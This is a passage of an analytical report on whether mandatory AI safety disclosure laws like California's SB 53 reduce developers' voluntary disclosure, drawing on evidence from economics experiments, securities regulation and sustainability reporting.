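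Developers get credit for exceeding a legal requirement only if readers know what the law requires. A customer who believes the law requires detailed system cards will see a long, candid card as mere compliance, even though California law requires only a summary. The developer then gets no credit for the extra detail, so the law has removed one of the reasons to publish it.

A reward for exceeding the minimum could also make extra disclosure a less reliable sign that a developer is careful. If governments favoured developers that published extra results when awarding contracts, half of the indifferent developers might publish them too. Only two in three of the companies publishing extra results would then be careful. Ariely, Bracha and Meier, in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, tested this part of the theory with monetary incentives. They reasoned that a good reputation depends on being seen,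 so payment should weaken the motive to do good more when people act in public, and their results supported this. Safety disclosure is also public, but a legal duty is not a payment, so the experiment supports the mechanism without showing that a mandate would trigger it.

Bénabou and Tirole also show that one person's good conduct can strengthen or weaken another's reason to follow, depending on whether people mainly seek honour or mainly fear stigma. Imagine ten developers whose concern for safety, out of 100, is 0, 40, 45, 50, 50, 50, 50, 55, 60 and 100. If only the most careful one publishes its evaluators' reports, observers rate it 56 points above the average silent developer. When the next most careful joins in, the gap between the average publisher and the average silent developer drops to 38, because publishing is less exceptional. The effect reverses once most developers publish.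 The gap is 38 when eight publish and rises to 56 when a ninth joins, because only the least careful is still silent. A law that turns a rare practice into a common one can therefore replace the pursuit of honour with the fear of stigma.

### The day-care fines

The best-known experiment in this field took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups over 20 weeks. A teacher had to wait with any child not collected by the four o'clock closing time. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

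Parents responded to the fine by coming late more often. The six centres averaged 8 late collections a week before the fine and 16 while it applied. The average stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, at 19 in the last four weeks. At the four centres that never charged a fine, the average fell from 10 to 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini gave two explanations and concluded that they couldn't tell from their data which was right. One is based on social norms: parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. A separate experiment lends this some support. Participants who had already received 60 shekels for taking part answered 50 IQ test questions. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those offered no further payment.

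The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they came late, even if they felt as obliged to be on time as before. Their contract didn't specify a consequence, so they had reason to fear something serious, such as the centre excluding their child. Once there was a fine, they could infer that the worst consequence was a small charge. Removing the fine didn't restore their earlier uncertainty, which would explain why they kept coming late.

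The day-care fine applied to the conduct that the centres wanted to stop, whereas a disclosure law sets no penalty for publishing more than the minimum. A developer could break SB 53 and treat the penalty as a price, but that would be a failure of compliance. The information explanation still applies fairly well. Before SB 53, a developer couldn't know how much openness would satisfy legislators. Now it has a list of ten subjects that California will accept, and if it used to publish more as a precaution, it has less reason to continue.

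Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. When a French city later fined late parents, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in the decision and justified the fine by citing the burden on staff. It also charged more for longer delays and could still exclude children, so parents had less reason to think they were buying a cheap service.

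### Experiments with compulsory minimums

A 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld is closer to a disclosure mandate. One participant, the agent, chose how much costly effort to make for another, the principal, who could leave the agent free or impose a minimum. On average, agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, apparently because they felt mistrusted. If agents had been purely selfish, they would have done nothing unless forced, and a minimum would have helped the principal.

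Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this effect. *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 2012 follow-up by Ziegelmeyer and co-authors did not generally find it. Kessler and Leider found in the same year that a minimum often did no harm when both parties had agreed to it. A statute that binds every large developer also signals less distrust of any one of them than a principal's order signals toward an agent, so this source of resentment is probably weaker for disclosure laws.

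In a public-goods game, each member of a group can keep money or pay it into a common pot that benefits everyone, and each earns the most by letting the others pay. Published safety research is somewhat similar, because one company bears the cost while rivals, regulators and the public can all use the results.

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, examined what happens when a tax makes part of a contribution compulsory. Economists in this field measure crowding out by how much voluntary giving falls for each unit of tax. They call it complete if, for example, someone who used to give 10 tokens gives 6 after paying a tax of 4. Her total contribution is still 10, which is 6 more than the law requires, so the tax has only made part of her usual contribution compulsory. If it had also weakened her motive to give, her voluntary giving would have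 fallen by more than 4.

Andreoni found that voluntary contributions fell by only roughly 70% of the tax, and the taxed participants were more cooperative overall. He took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing, as well as caring about the total. Some of the increase could also have come from people whom the tax forced to pay more than they would have chosen. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* could not reject complete crowding out in two of three comparisons, and found it incomplete in the one most like Andreoni's. If the tax did not change people's motives, one would expect complete crowding out, with voluntary contributions falling by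 the full amount of the tax.

Kocher and colleagues distinguished generous participants from the others, which makes their experiment more informative about disclosure beyond a minimum. They put 144 participants at a Beijing university into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. Each token contributed returned 0.6 tokens to every member of the group, so contributing increased the group's total but left the contributor with less. Everyone decided how much to contribute once with no minimum and once with a compulsory minimum of either 2 or 7 tokens.

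| Participants, by what they gave without a minimum | Average gift without a minimum | Average gift with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum of 2:** everyone | 7.58 | 7.69 |
| Gave 0 to 2 | 0.36 | 4.50 |
| Gave more than 2 | 10.76 | 9.10 |
| **Minimum of 7:** everyone | 8.44 | 10.92 |
| Gave 0 to 7 | 2.90 | 9.40 |
| Gave more than 7 | 12.40 | 12.00 |

The low minimum hardly changed the average contribution. People who had already been giving more than 2 tokens cut their contributions by 1.66 tokens, about a fifth of what they had given above the minimum, which almost cancelled the increase from people the rule forced to give more. Under the higher minimum, the drop among generous participants was small and could easily have been chance. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people may treat a minimum as a reference point and give less if it is well below what most of them already give. They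 advise policymakers not to set minimums too low.

Some of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. People's choices vary from round to round, so those who gave an unusually large amount in one round will tend to give less in another, whatever the rules. The same tendency could partly explain why the least generous participants gave more than the required minimum. It less easily explains why the generous ones cut back so much more under the low minimum than under the high one.

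A more recent experiment is less encouraging about high minimums. Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025), in *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, let participants spend part of their money on offsetting carbon emissions. Group members later saw one another's photographs next to the amount each had given, so reputation was at stake. Participants who had been giving more than the minimum cut back, whether it was 10% or 30% of their money. Those who had been giving less increased their giving only to the minimum. Total giving fell with the 10% minimum, because many people had been giving more than that, and rose with the 30% minimum, because more people had to increase their giving.

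Pessimism seems to be part of the reason. The generous participants expected others in their group to cut back more than they really did, and people who expected less from others gave less themselves. Letting the group vote on the minimum made no material difference, but in a second experiment by Kocher and colleagues, there was less crowding out when group members could choose whether to have a minimum.

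Given these results, the level of the minimum matters. The leading developers already made some disclosures that went beyond what SB 53 requires, so for them the law resembles the low minimums that most participants were already exceeding. It resembles a high minimum for a developer that had published little.

### From people to companies

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty experiments on incentives and found that crowding out was common and that the opposite occurred less often. They identify four ways an incentive can change behaviour beyond its effect on costs. It can reveal something about whoever imposed it, suggest what conduct is appropriate, threaten people's sense of autonomy, or influence how they acquire new preferences. They also conclude that well-designed fines and subsidies can minimise the damage and even make incentives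 and good motives reinforce each other.

Most of this evidence comes from individuals making small decisions, and a company with lawyers and shareholders may behave differently. A company can still learn from a statute what the government will accept and take the statutory list as a description of proper conduct, so two of the four mechanisms could affect it almost as they affect a person. The other two, including feeling insulted by the statute, would have to work through its employees.

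Employees' motives could matter a great deal at AI developers, where researchers run the tests and write much of what the company publishes. Some may consider openness part of their job as scientists. If a legal department takes over the framework because a mistake could now bring a penalty, those researchers may come to see all safety disclosure as compliance work. Colleagues would also start asking anyone who proposed publishing an extra result whether the law requires it. This mechanism is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it inside a company.

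A mandate might also weaken a developer's motive to build a reputation for leading on transparency. A developer that published a safety framework before its rivals could point to it when recruiting staff or meeting legislators. Once the law requires those rivals to publish one too, having a framework no longer sets the developer apart. Whether it then looks for a new way to lead depends on whether recruits and legislators notice when a framework is better than the law requires.

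### Publishing to keep regulation away

Companies may also act voluntarily to stop a law from passing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for pollution. People who want stricter rules must pay to organise and lobby for them, and companies can deter them by reducing pollution first. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to campaigners and cost them 40 to obtain. If companies voluntarily deliver improvements worth 60, the law would add only 40, which is no more than the campaign would cost. If the campaigners were less well organised and the law would cost them 70 to obtain, companies would need to deliver only 30.

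Maxwell and colleagues found a matching pattern in American data on toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and companies cut their toxic releases as that threat grew. They also identified conditions under which this kind of self-regulation leaves everyone better off, once savings on political campaigning are counted.

If AI developers published frameworks partly to prevent a law, passing the law removes that part of their motive. In the example, improvements worth 60 made sense only because they prevented a law worth 100. A company with no other reason to provide them would drop whatever the new law didn't require. This is the clearest reason to expect a profit-seeking company to cut back to the legal minimum, because it doesn't depend on anyone's pride or conscience.

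But the threat of regulation rarely ends with one statute. Suppose the new law delivers 50 of the 100, and campaigners could get the rest at a further cost of 40. Companies would then have to volunteer another 10 to stop them. In a review of Lyon and Maxwell's 2004 book *Corporate Environmentalism and Public Policy*, Healy notes that the theory covers companies that exceed current legal requirements as well as those that act before any law exists. AI developers face such a threat in New York, where officials may consider additional publication requirements. A developer that wants to avoid these requirements has a reason to keep publishing material that would make them look unnecessary.

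The motive also makes it harder to estimate what developers would have disclosed if SB 53 had failed. If legislators had then lost interest, developers would have had less reason to publish than they did while the bill was pending, so disclosure under the law should be compared with a lower level than that of 2025. If the failure had instead prompted a stronger bill, developers might have published more.

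Companies may already have other reasons to do more than the law requires. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions that pollution may be a sign of wasteful production, in which case reducing it also saves money. Similarly, a developer might publish detailed tests because outside researchers find errors in them. A mandate would not remove that benefit.

### How a law can raise expectations

People may also learn from a legal minimum what others expect of them. Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt (2017), in *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, ran a public-goods game in which some players had more money than others. The minimum was either the same amount for everyone, the same share of each player's money, or a share that was higher for richer players. They found that the minimums had a "norm-giving character" and could increase average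 contributions. The rising share produced the highest contributions, and richer players gave a larger share of their money under it. SB 53 similarly places most of its duties on the largest developers, which may encourage the view that the biggest companies owe the public the most information.

Employees can also use such a norm. A researcher who wants to publish a test result no longer has to rely on colleagues sharing her values. She can argue that the state recognises a public interest in the subject and that SB 53 explicitly encourages developers to exceed industry best practice. This could offset some of the damage if lawyers become more involved in writing disclosures.

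A mandate also exposes companies that do little. Outsiders may not notice a missing framework when no developer has to publish one. If all large developers must publish one on the same ten subjects, journalists and researchers can compare them and see which is vaguest. The companies with the vaguest frameworks then have a reason to add detail even if the law would accept less, just as the last developer to stay silent faced the most pressure in the example of the ten developers.

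Leaders might also disclose more when laggards do. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, participants on average gave more when the rest of their group gave more, so a minimum that raises the lowest contributions can lead the others to give more too. The generous participants in the carbon experiment cut back partly because they had to guess how much the rest of their group would give, and they guessed too low. AI developers can read one another's frameworks and system cards, so they have a chance to correct that mistake before deciding what to publish next.

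## What happened to voluntary disclosure when securities law required more?

Stock market regulators have repeatedly required companies to disclose more, and accounting researchers have studied whether companies then disclosed more or less voluntarily. They usually count management forecasts, also known as earnings guidance, in which a company predicts its own profits. These forecasts are a useful measure because companies in most countries issue them by choice, and researchers can later check them against the profits the company reports.

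Voluntary disclosure fell under some mandates but not others. American companies gave less guidance when they filed more compulsory reports on events. Companies in countries that adopted international accounting standards gave more guidance, and many European banks kept publishing figures that regulators had first made public in one-off releases. The mandates affected voluntary disclosure in different ways. A compulsory report can give investors much the same information as a voluntary statement, make voluntary statements easier to check, or lead investors to expect further disclosure.

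### When a compulsory report covers similar ground

A company listed in the United States must file a report called Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) soon after certain important events. On August 23, 2004, the SEC lengthened the list of events and shortened the deadline to four business days. Companies now had to report, for example, signing or ending a major contract or writing down the value of their assets. The added events accounted for over half of all filings under the new rules, according to *The New Form 8-K Disclosures* (Lerman and Livnat, 2010).

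*Voluntary and mandatory disclosures* (Noh, So and Weber, 2019) examined the relation between guidance and 8-Ks before and after the list of events requiring an 8-K grew in 2004. More 8-Ks were associated with less guidance, and this relation strengthened after the change. Companies had previously filed more 8-Ks as their profits declined, but that link weakened. Noh and colleagues concluded that companies had begun to use 8-Ks for general news as well as bad news, and so had less reason to issue guidance.

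Falling profits could explain part of this pattern without any substitution. Houston, Lev and Tucker's *To Guide or Not to Guide?* found that poor performance was the main reason companies stopped giving quarterly guidance, so a struggling company might both file 8-Ks about its troubles and drop its guidance. But if falling profits were the whole explanation, the relation between 8-Ks and guidance should have weakened after 2004, when 8-Ks became less tied to falling profits. It strengthened instead, which favours the substitution account.

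The timing is less conclusive. Houston and colleagues also describe influential institutions urging managers to give up quarterly guidance, so some companies may have been following that advice. Raw counts of 8-Ks are also awkward for studying crowding out, because they mix required disclosures with news that companies release by choice. *Measuring Disclosure Using 8-K Filings* (He and Plumlee, 2019) classifies three of the form's items as voluntary, including the one for "other events".

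A company can stop issuing voluntary guidance even when compulsory reports replace only part of its content. Suppose guidance costs a company 10 and brings a benefit of 12 by improving investors' opinion of it. If compulsory 8-Ks already give investors a quarter of what they would learn from the guidance, the benefit falls to 9 and the company stops issuing guidance. Investors then get a quarter of the content from the 8-Ks and lose the rest.

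Breuer, Hombach and Mueller found in *When You Talk, I Remain Silent* that unregulated companies also disclosed less voluntarily when regulated ones had to report. They cut back more where investors could learn more about the unregulated companies from the regulated companies' reports. If both groups cut back, comparing companies inside and outside a mandate will understate the crowding out. A developer too small for most of SB 53's duties might similarly rely on its larger rivals' frameworks to explain the industry's methods.

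If compulsory reports displace voluntary ones, companies that reveal less in their compulsory filings should volunteer more. Heinle, Samuels and Taylor (2023), in *Disclosure Substitution*, tested this with contracts that companies must file but may redact where the details would harm their competitive position. American Airlines, for example, redacted the prices, payment terms and delivery details in an agreement to buy aircraft. An earnings forecast gives investors some idea of how such a deal will affect the company without telling rivals what it pays for a plane. In their model, detailed and summary disclosures have separate costs, so a manager who finds detailed disclosure too costly turns to summary disclosure instead.

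The data fit the prediction, but the effect is small after accounting for differences between companies. Across 27,401 company-years, companies issued at least one forecast in 50% of the years when they had redacted nothing, 59% when they had filed one redacted document and 72% when they had filed four or more. Overall, companies that redacted were 10 percentage points more likely to forecast. When Heinle and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years, and allowed for other changes in its circumstances, the gap shrank to 3 points. Most of the original gap therefore reflected differences between companies that redact and those that don't. Even the remaining 3 points may not be entirely an effect of redaction, since a company negotiating an important deal could have other reasons to both redact and forecast.

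More forecasts also don't guarantee that investors recover the information a company redacted. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2022), in *Does Voluntary Non-earnings Disclosure Substitute for Redacted Proprietary Contract Information?*, suggest that earnings disclosures may be too general to replace redacted contract details. This applies particularly to research and licensing contracts, whose details are commercially sensitive and useful to investors. SB 53 allows redactions for similar reasons. A developer that redacts the details of a dangerous capability might compensate with a blog post about its overall approach to safety, but the post would not help an outside expert judge whether the developer had tested for that capability properly.

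Voluntary disclosure can add information even when companies must already disclose the same figure. American accounting rules in effect require companies to forecast their annual tax rate when they prepare quarterly accounts. Some companies also voluntarily forecast the rate in calls with analysts. In *A Tale of Two Forecasts*, Chen, Chi and Shevlin found that managers were more likely to do so when their company's taxes were complicated, and that the voluntary forecast contained information the compulsory one lacked. A rule for calculating a figure may stop managers from using everything they know, and they can disclose the rest voluntarily.

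Safety disclosure rules probably leave even more room for voluntary disclosure. In the summary that SB 53 requires, a developer might report that a model stayed below the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. The developer needn't report how close the model came, which tasks it failed or whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out its abilities. Whether a developer keeps publishing these details depends on whether its readers still want them after seeing the summary.

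### When a compulsory report makes a forecast easier to check

The confirmation hypothesis, in which a later audited report makes a manager's forecast believable, predicts the opposite result.

*Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements* (Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar, 2012) tested whether companies disclose more voluntarily when auditors check their accounts more thoroughly, using audit fees as the measure of thoroughness. Companies that committed to higher fees issued forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more specific, timely and accurate. Investors also learned more from them.

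However, a company partly chooses how much auditing to buy, and a naturally open company might both buy more and forecast more. Ball and colleagues used a statistical model of audit fees to allow for this. But forecasting could also raise audit fees, which would explain part of the association they found. *How do auditors view managers' disclosure strategy?* (Krishnan, Pevzner and Sengupta, 2012) found that companies paid higher fees if they were more likely to forecast, or forecast more often or more precisely. Auditors may charge these companies more because a manager who has publicly forecast a certain profit has a motive to manipulate the accounts to match.

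The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 allowed a better test, because it forced Andersen's clients to change auditors. The new auditors seem to have been stricter. Dyck, Morse and Zingales had earlier found them about four times as likely to reveal a fraud from 2001 or 2002 as other companies' auditors. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues (2017), in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared the former Andersen clients' forecasts before and after the switch with those of other companies over the same period.

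Relative to the other companies, former Andersen clients increased their number of forecasts by 13.0% of the sample average. They also released bad news earlier, and share prices responded more strongly to their forecasts, as one would expect if investors had come to trust them more. The increase in forecasting appeared among older companies but not younger ones. Frankel and colleagues expected that older companies had found it harder to leave a weak auditor voluntarily.

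Frankel and colleagues also measured how specific forecasts were, which makes their study relevant to dilution. They gave an exact figure a score of 4, a range 3, an open-ended estimate such as "at least $2 a share" 2, a verbal prediction 1 and no forecast 0. Former Andersen clients raised their score by 14.1% of the sample average. Some of this increase may reflect companies that started forecasting, since no forecast scores 0. But when former Andersen clients gave a range, it also tended to become narrower. One could score the capability thresholds in safety frameworks similarly.

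Some of Andersen's clients may also have disclosed more to reassure investors, because the auditor's involvement in the Enron scandal had made their accounts suspect. Frankel and colleagues answer that the rise in disclosure after Enron announced its losses in October 2001 falls in their "before" period, so it can't explain a further rise after the switch. But Andersen's own collapse came later and could have prompted companies to reassure investors again. Still, the rise after the switch is better evidence for the confirmation hypothesis than the audit fees are, because the companies didn't choose when to get a stricter auditor.

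Neither study examined a new duty to disclose. Andersen's clients already had to publish audited accounts, and the switch made those accounts more reliable. The results are therefore more relevant to the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 than to California's rules, which require publication but not an audit.

International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which many countries made compulsory for listed companies, come closer to a disclosure mandate. Li and Yang (2016), in *Mandatory financial reporting and voluntary disclosure*, compared companies in 20 countries that adopted the standards with companies in seven that did not. Adoption increased both the share of companies that issued forecasts and the number they issued. The standards cover how companies report past results, so they gave investors little information about future profits but a more reliable way to judge earlier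 forecasts.

Li and Yang found a larger increase in countries whose legal systems rest mainly on written codes, where companies had weaker incentives to disclose before the change. This fits the model by Banerjee and colleagues, in which better public information tends to increase voluntary disclosure where few companies disclose and reduce it where most already do. The leading AI developers resemble the companies that were already open, so the average increase after IFRS may overstate how much a mandate would increase their voluntary disclosure. A developer that had published almost nothing would have more room to increase its disclosure.

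Greater demand for information also contributed, alongside checking. Li and Yang found evidence that IFRS improved the quality of reported earnings and that shareholders and analysts began to demand more information. A safety mandate could also enlarge the audience for safety disclosures if comparable documents attracted readers who had ignored the earlier ones. But Frankel and colleagues point out that countries introduced other reforms at around the same time as IFRS, so it is hard to credit IFRS with the whole increase in voluntary disclosure.

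In another international study, Ng, Tsang and Yang found that companies became more likely to issue forecasts after adopting IFRS, and that the change appeared permanent. Forecasts also became more informative to investors in countries with stronger legal enforcement, as one would expect if investors trust forecasts more when companies face real penalties for false accounts.

South Korea appears to be the exception. It made IFRS compulsory in 2011, after letting companies adopt the standards voluntarily in 2009 or 2010. Rhee, Yoo and Cha (2016), in *The Effect Of IFRS Adoption On Likelihood Of Management Earnings Forecasts*, analysed 12,897 company-years and found that companies that waited until 2011 became less likely to issue earnings forecasts afterwards, while early adopters showed no significant change. They attributed the fall to investors needing forecasts less once the accounts had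 improved.

Their annual figures make this hard to accept. The share of Korean companies issuing forecasts peaked at 22% in 2006 and had already fallen to 12% by 2010, the year before the mandate. It was 11% in 2011 and 13% in 2012, then dropped to 6% in 2013. Most of the decline came before the mandate, and the sharpest later drop came two years after it took effect. Rhee and colleagues report that their result survives an adjustment for the 2008 financial crisis. But the early adopters numbered only about 50 companies a year, too few to show reliably what would have happened without a mandate.

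### When investors expect to see the figures again

During the eurozone debt crisis, investors worried about how much European banks had lent to the governments of Portugal, Ireland, Italy, Greece and Spain. Accounting rules did not require banks to list these loans country by country. Supervisors ran stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe economic shock, and used them to get the figures published. In July 2010 they asked the 91 tested banks to state their lending to each government, and most did. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority itself published more detailed tables for each bank, but it did not commit to doing so regularly.

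*Mandatory supervisory disclosure, voluntary disclosure, and risk-taking of financial institutions* (Bischof and Daske, 2012) looked at whether banks then included the same information in their own reports. It used 2,012 reports from 82 tested banks and two comparison groups. The first group was 104 banks that no European stress test covered. The second was 87 insurers, which also held government debt but whose individual figures supervisors did not publish. The table shows the share that disclosed each item in the last report before supervisors first released it and in each of the two reports after.

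| Item, and when supervisors first released it | Tested banks: before, after, next | Comparison companies: before, after, next |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to each government (July 2010) | 10%, 26%, 41% | 3%, 5%, 10% |
| How the bank's accounts classify that debt (July 2011) | 21%, 70%, 81% | 3%, 15%, 19% |
| When that debt falls due (July 2011) | 4%, 38%, 47% | 1%, 12%, 12% |
| Other lending in each country (July 2011) | 15%, 29%, 32% | 2%, 1%, 8% |

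Tested banks increased their disclosure much more than the comparison companies did. The share disclosing the accounting classification rose by 49 percentage points among tested banks and 12 among the others. The timing helps separate the effect of the supervisors' releases from that of general alarm about government debt. Investors had been worried since at least 2010, but disclosure of the accounting classification and the due dates jumped only after supervisors published those details in 2011.

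Bischof and Daske explain this by the difficulty of disclosing something for the first time. A bank has to build a system to collect the figures, and investors may react badly to what they reveal. Once supervisors have made a bank disclose, doing so again is easier. Bischof and Daske cite a similar finding from Botosan and Harris in 2000, that companies which had once published quarterly results for separate parts of their business were more likely to do so again. Investors who have seen a figure also know that the bank can produce it, so they have more reason to be suspicious if the bank stops publishing it.

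The evidence is weaker for 2010. The tested banks' disclosure of lending to each government rose by 16 points immediately after the first release and by another 15 in the following report, which looks as much like a continuing trend as a response to one event. When Bischof and Daske adjusted for differences such as size, the tested banks no longer disclosed this item significantly sooner than the others. National regulators may also have pressed banks privately. Italy's regulator publicly called for more disclosure in August 2011, although leaving out the ten Italian companies that first disclosed at that time barely changed the results.

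HousingWire's *Bank sovereign-debt disclosures get muddied* reports that some banks were failing to update their government-debt figures in August 2010, only a month after the first release. This is consistent with the finding that disclosure increased, because the two accounts use different starting points. The share of tested banks that included these figures in their own reports rose from 10% before the release to 26% just after it, but about three-quarters of the banks did not repeat what most of them had told the public in July.

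The lapsed updates show that a one-off mandate doesn't guarantee continued disclosure. They are not evidence of crowding out, because these banks might have published nothing without the release. The banks that kept disclosing also had better news to report. Bischof and Daske found that banks with relatively little lending to the five governments, or with shrinking exposure, tended to disclose sooner.

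The other banks' shares may have become more expensive to trade because those banks had not committed to continuing the disclosures. In the published version of their study, *Mandatory Disclosure, Voluntary Disclosure, and Stock Market Liquidity*, Bischof and Daske (2013) measured the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell a bank's shares. This gap widens when traders fear that others know more than they do. It generally grew for tested banks after the 2011 test, and the whole increase came from the banks that had made no commitment. Some of these banks may have been riskier, which would explain part of the increase.

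SB 53 makes a developer publish a report with each new frontier model, so the required items will recur regardless of what readers expect, but expectations matter for the optional ones. If a developer publishes an outside evaluator's full report with one model, readers will notice if the next model comes without one. Fear of creating that expectation could stop a developer from publishing the first report. The tested banks didn't face that choice, because supervisors had already made the first disclosure happen.

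### When does the public lose information?

Replacing voluntary disclosure with mandatory disclosure is harmless if the public can still learn the same facts, as early and in as much detail. If a developer deletes a web page about its safety committee because its mandatory framework now contains the same description, it discloses less voluntarily, but readers lose nothing. If it replaces detailed test results with the short summary that SB 53 requires, readers lose information, even though both documents cover the same tests.

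The decline in American guidance lies somewhere in between. An investor who learns from an 8-K that a company has lost a contract can lower their estimate of its profits, but doesn't find out how managers expect the rest of the business to perform. Investors did get useful news from the new filings. *The Disappearing Earnings Announcement Premium* found that shares earned an extra 0.32% around 8-K filings. It suggests the 2004 rules may help explain why shares no longer earn unusually high returns around earnings announcements, since news that used to arrive with the results may now arrive earlier. Whether investors gained overall depends on how much the missing guidance would have told them about the future.

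Houston and colleagues found no support for the claim that companies provide more forward-looking information of other kinds after they stop issuing quarterly guidance. The companies stopped for many reasons, so the finding doesn't show how a mandate affects voluntary disclosure. Still, a researcher who sees a voluntary disclosure disappear should check whether anything replaced it before assuming that something did.

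Redactions give a clearer example of loss. In 2019 the SEC reduced its oversight of the details companies redact from their contracts. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that companies then redacted more often and that insider trading became more pronounced. Thompson and colleagues concluded that at least some of the redacted information mattered to investors. Share prices did not take longer to reflect news, so the harm to the wider market is less certain. Any extra forecasts companies issued to make up for the redactions evidently didn't remove the insiders' advantage.

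China required some listed companies to issue quarterly earnings guidance from 2007 to 2018. *The Causal Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Earnings Guidance on Corporate Information Environment* (Wang 2025) compares these companies with others after the requirement ended. Fewer analysts followed the companies released from the requirement, they received fewer site visits, and their share prices reflected less information about current and future earnings. If the requirement had only displaced voluntary disclosure of equal value, ending it should have left investors about as well informed as before.

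The Chinese companies could have continued to issue guidance voluntarily, but whatever they published did not make up for the end of the mandate. This suggests that the mandate had added more information than it crowded out, although Wang measured how well informed investors were and not how many voluntary statements companies made. Wang also found a benefit to ending the mandate, as the companies then spent more on research and development. This is consistent with managers feeling less pressure to produce short-term profits.

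The public can lose something when a voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory, even if its text stays the same. Until 2008, American companies with less than $25 million of publicly held shares could file a shorter annual report, but some chose to file the full version. The SEC then abolished the short form, so these companies had to file what they had been filing by choice. Cabezon (2018), in *The Effect of Mandatory Information Disclosure on Financial Constraints*, compared them with slightly larger companies that had always had to file the full report.

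The small companies' reports did not get shorter, so there was no sign that they were leaving out detail. But on measures that Cabezon took from the text of company reports, their difficulty in raising money from shareholders rose by 0.20 standard deviations, while their difficulty in borrowing fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Cabezon's explanation is that a full report had helped good companies to stand out until weak companies had to file one too. Lenders cared more about monitoring a company in future, and the mandate guaranteed that they would keep getting the reports.

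The change coincided with the financial crisis, which could have affected small companies' access to money in many other ways. Cabezon's results held up under several checks against this explanation. A developer that published a safety framework before SB 53 is in a similar position to these companies. Its framework no longer sets it apart, but readers can now count on the developer to keep publishing one.

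## What happened when environmental and sustainability reporting became compulsory?

Many governments require companies to report on their pollution, workplace safety or dealings with nearby communities. Researchers usually call this sustainability reporting or corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting. The rules resemble AI safety laws more closely than securities rules do, because much of the information concerns harm to people outside the company.

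As with AI, companies had published a good deal before any general mandate. Christensen, Hail and Leuz reported in *Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* (2021) that 83% of companies registered with the US SEC included some sustainability information in their filings. About half of all registered companies offered fairly generic statements, so boilerplate was common even when companies could choose what to write.

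### What the 2021 review concluded

Christensen and colleagues considered what would happen if American listed companies had to follow a common set of sustainability reporting standards. They thought companies would probably keep publishing more than the standards required, and that the standards might improve the extra material. But they treated this as a premise and cited no study that had measured it.

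They were more worried about vagueness. A company that doesn't want to reveal much can comply with a rule by publishing boilerplate that would fit any company, and they expected a mandate to make this more common. They warned that because readers have limited time, boilerplate can obscure or crowd out more relevant disclosures. Their example was the United Kingdom's Modern Slavery Act of 2015, which many companies satisfied with standard wording. The example shows that a compulsory statement can contain very little, but it shows crowding out only if the companies would otherwise have published something better.

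Christensen and colleagues say that more specific standards leave less room for boilerplate but suit fewer companies. A rule that requires companies to report their carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes is hard to satisfy with general prose. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach each of ten subjects, so it is closer to the less specific rules that worried them.

The review also gives evidence of what companies would have done without a mandate. The number of companies reporting voluntarily had risen steadily for 25 years, and Christensen and colleagues expected it to keep rising. Disasters also led companies to disclose more, as other oil companies did after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989. A mandate could therefore crowd out some voluntary disclosure even if companies published as much as before, because they might have published more without it.

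### Effects on pollution and safety

Most research on these mandates is about whether companies behaved better, and much less of it is about whether they disclosed more than the rule required. The table separates these two questions.

| Rule | Effect on conduct | Evidence on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| US greenhouse gas reporting (2010) | Emissions fell by 7.9% at the facilities studied | The estimate covers emissions only |
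| US mine-safety disclosure (2010) | Mines became safer and less productive | Filings repeated facts already on a government website |
| UK carbon reporting (2013) | Emissions fell by 10% to 18% | The estimates cover emissions only |
| Mandates in China, Denmark, Malaysia and South Africa (before 2011) | Pollution fell in Chinese cities with more regulated companies | More and better disclosure, and more voluntary outside checks |
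| EU non-financial reporting directive (2014) | Companies increased social and environmental activities before the duty began | Reports became harder to read at companies that waited for the duty |

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is an early and influential American example. Each year, industrial facilities report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. Maxwell and colleagues used toxic-release data to study the threat of regulation. But the inventory can't show crowding out, because a company could reduce its releases of listed chemicals while saying less about unlisted ones, and only the first change would appear in the data.

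A later American rule shows that where information appears can matter. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners to include in their SEC filings safety information that was already on a government website. This put the information in front of more people, and Christensen and colleagues report that mines then became safer and less productive. Something similar could happen if a developer had to repeat in its safety framework a finding that few people had noticed in a long technical paper.

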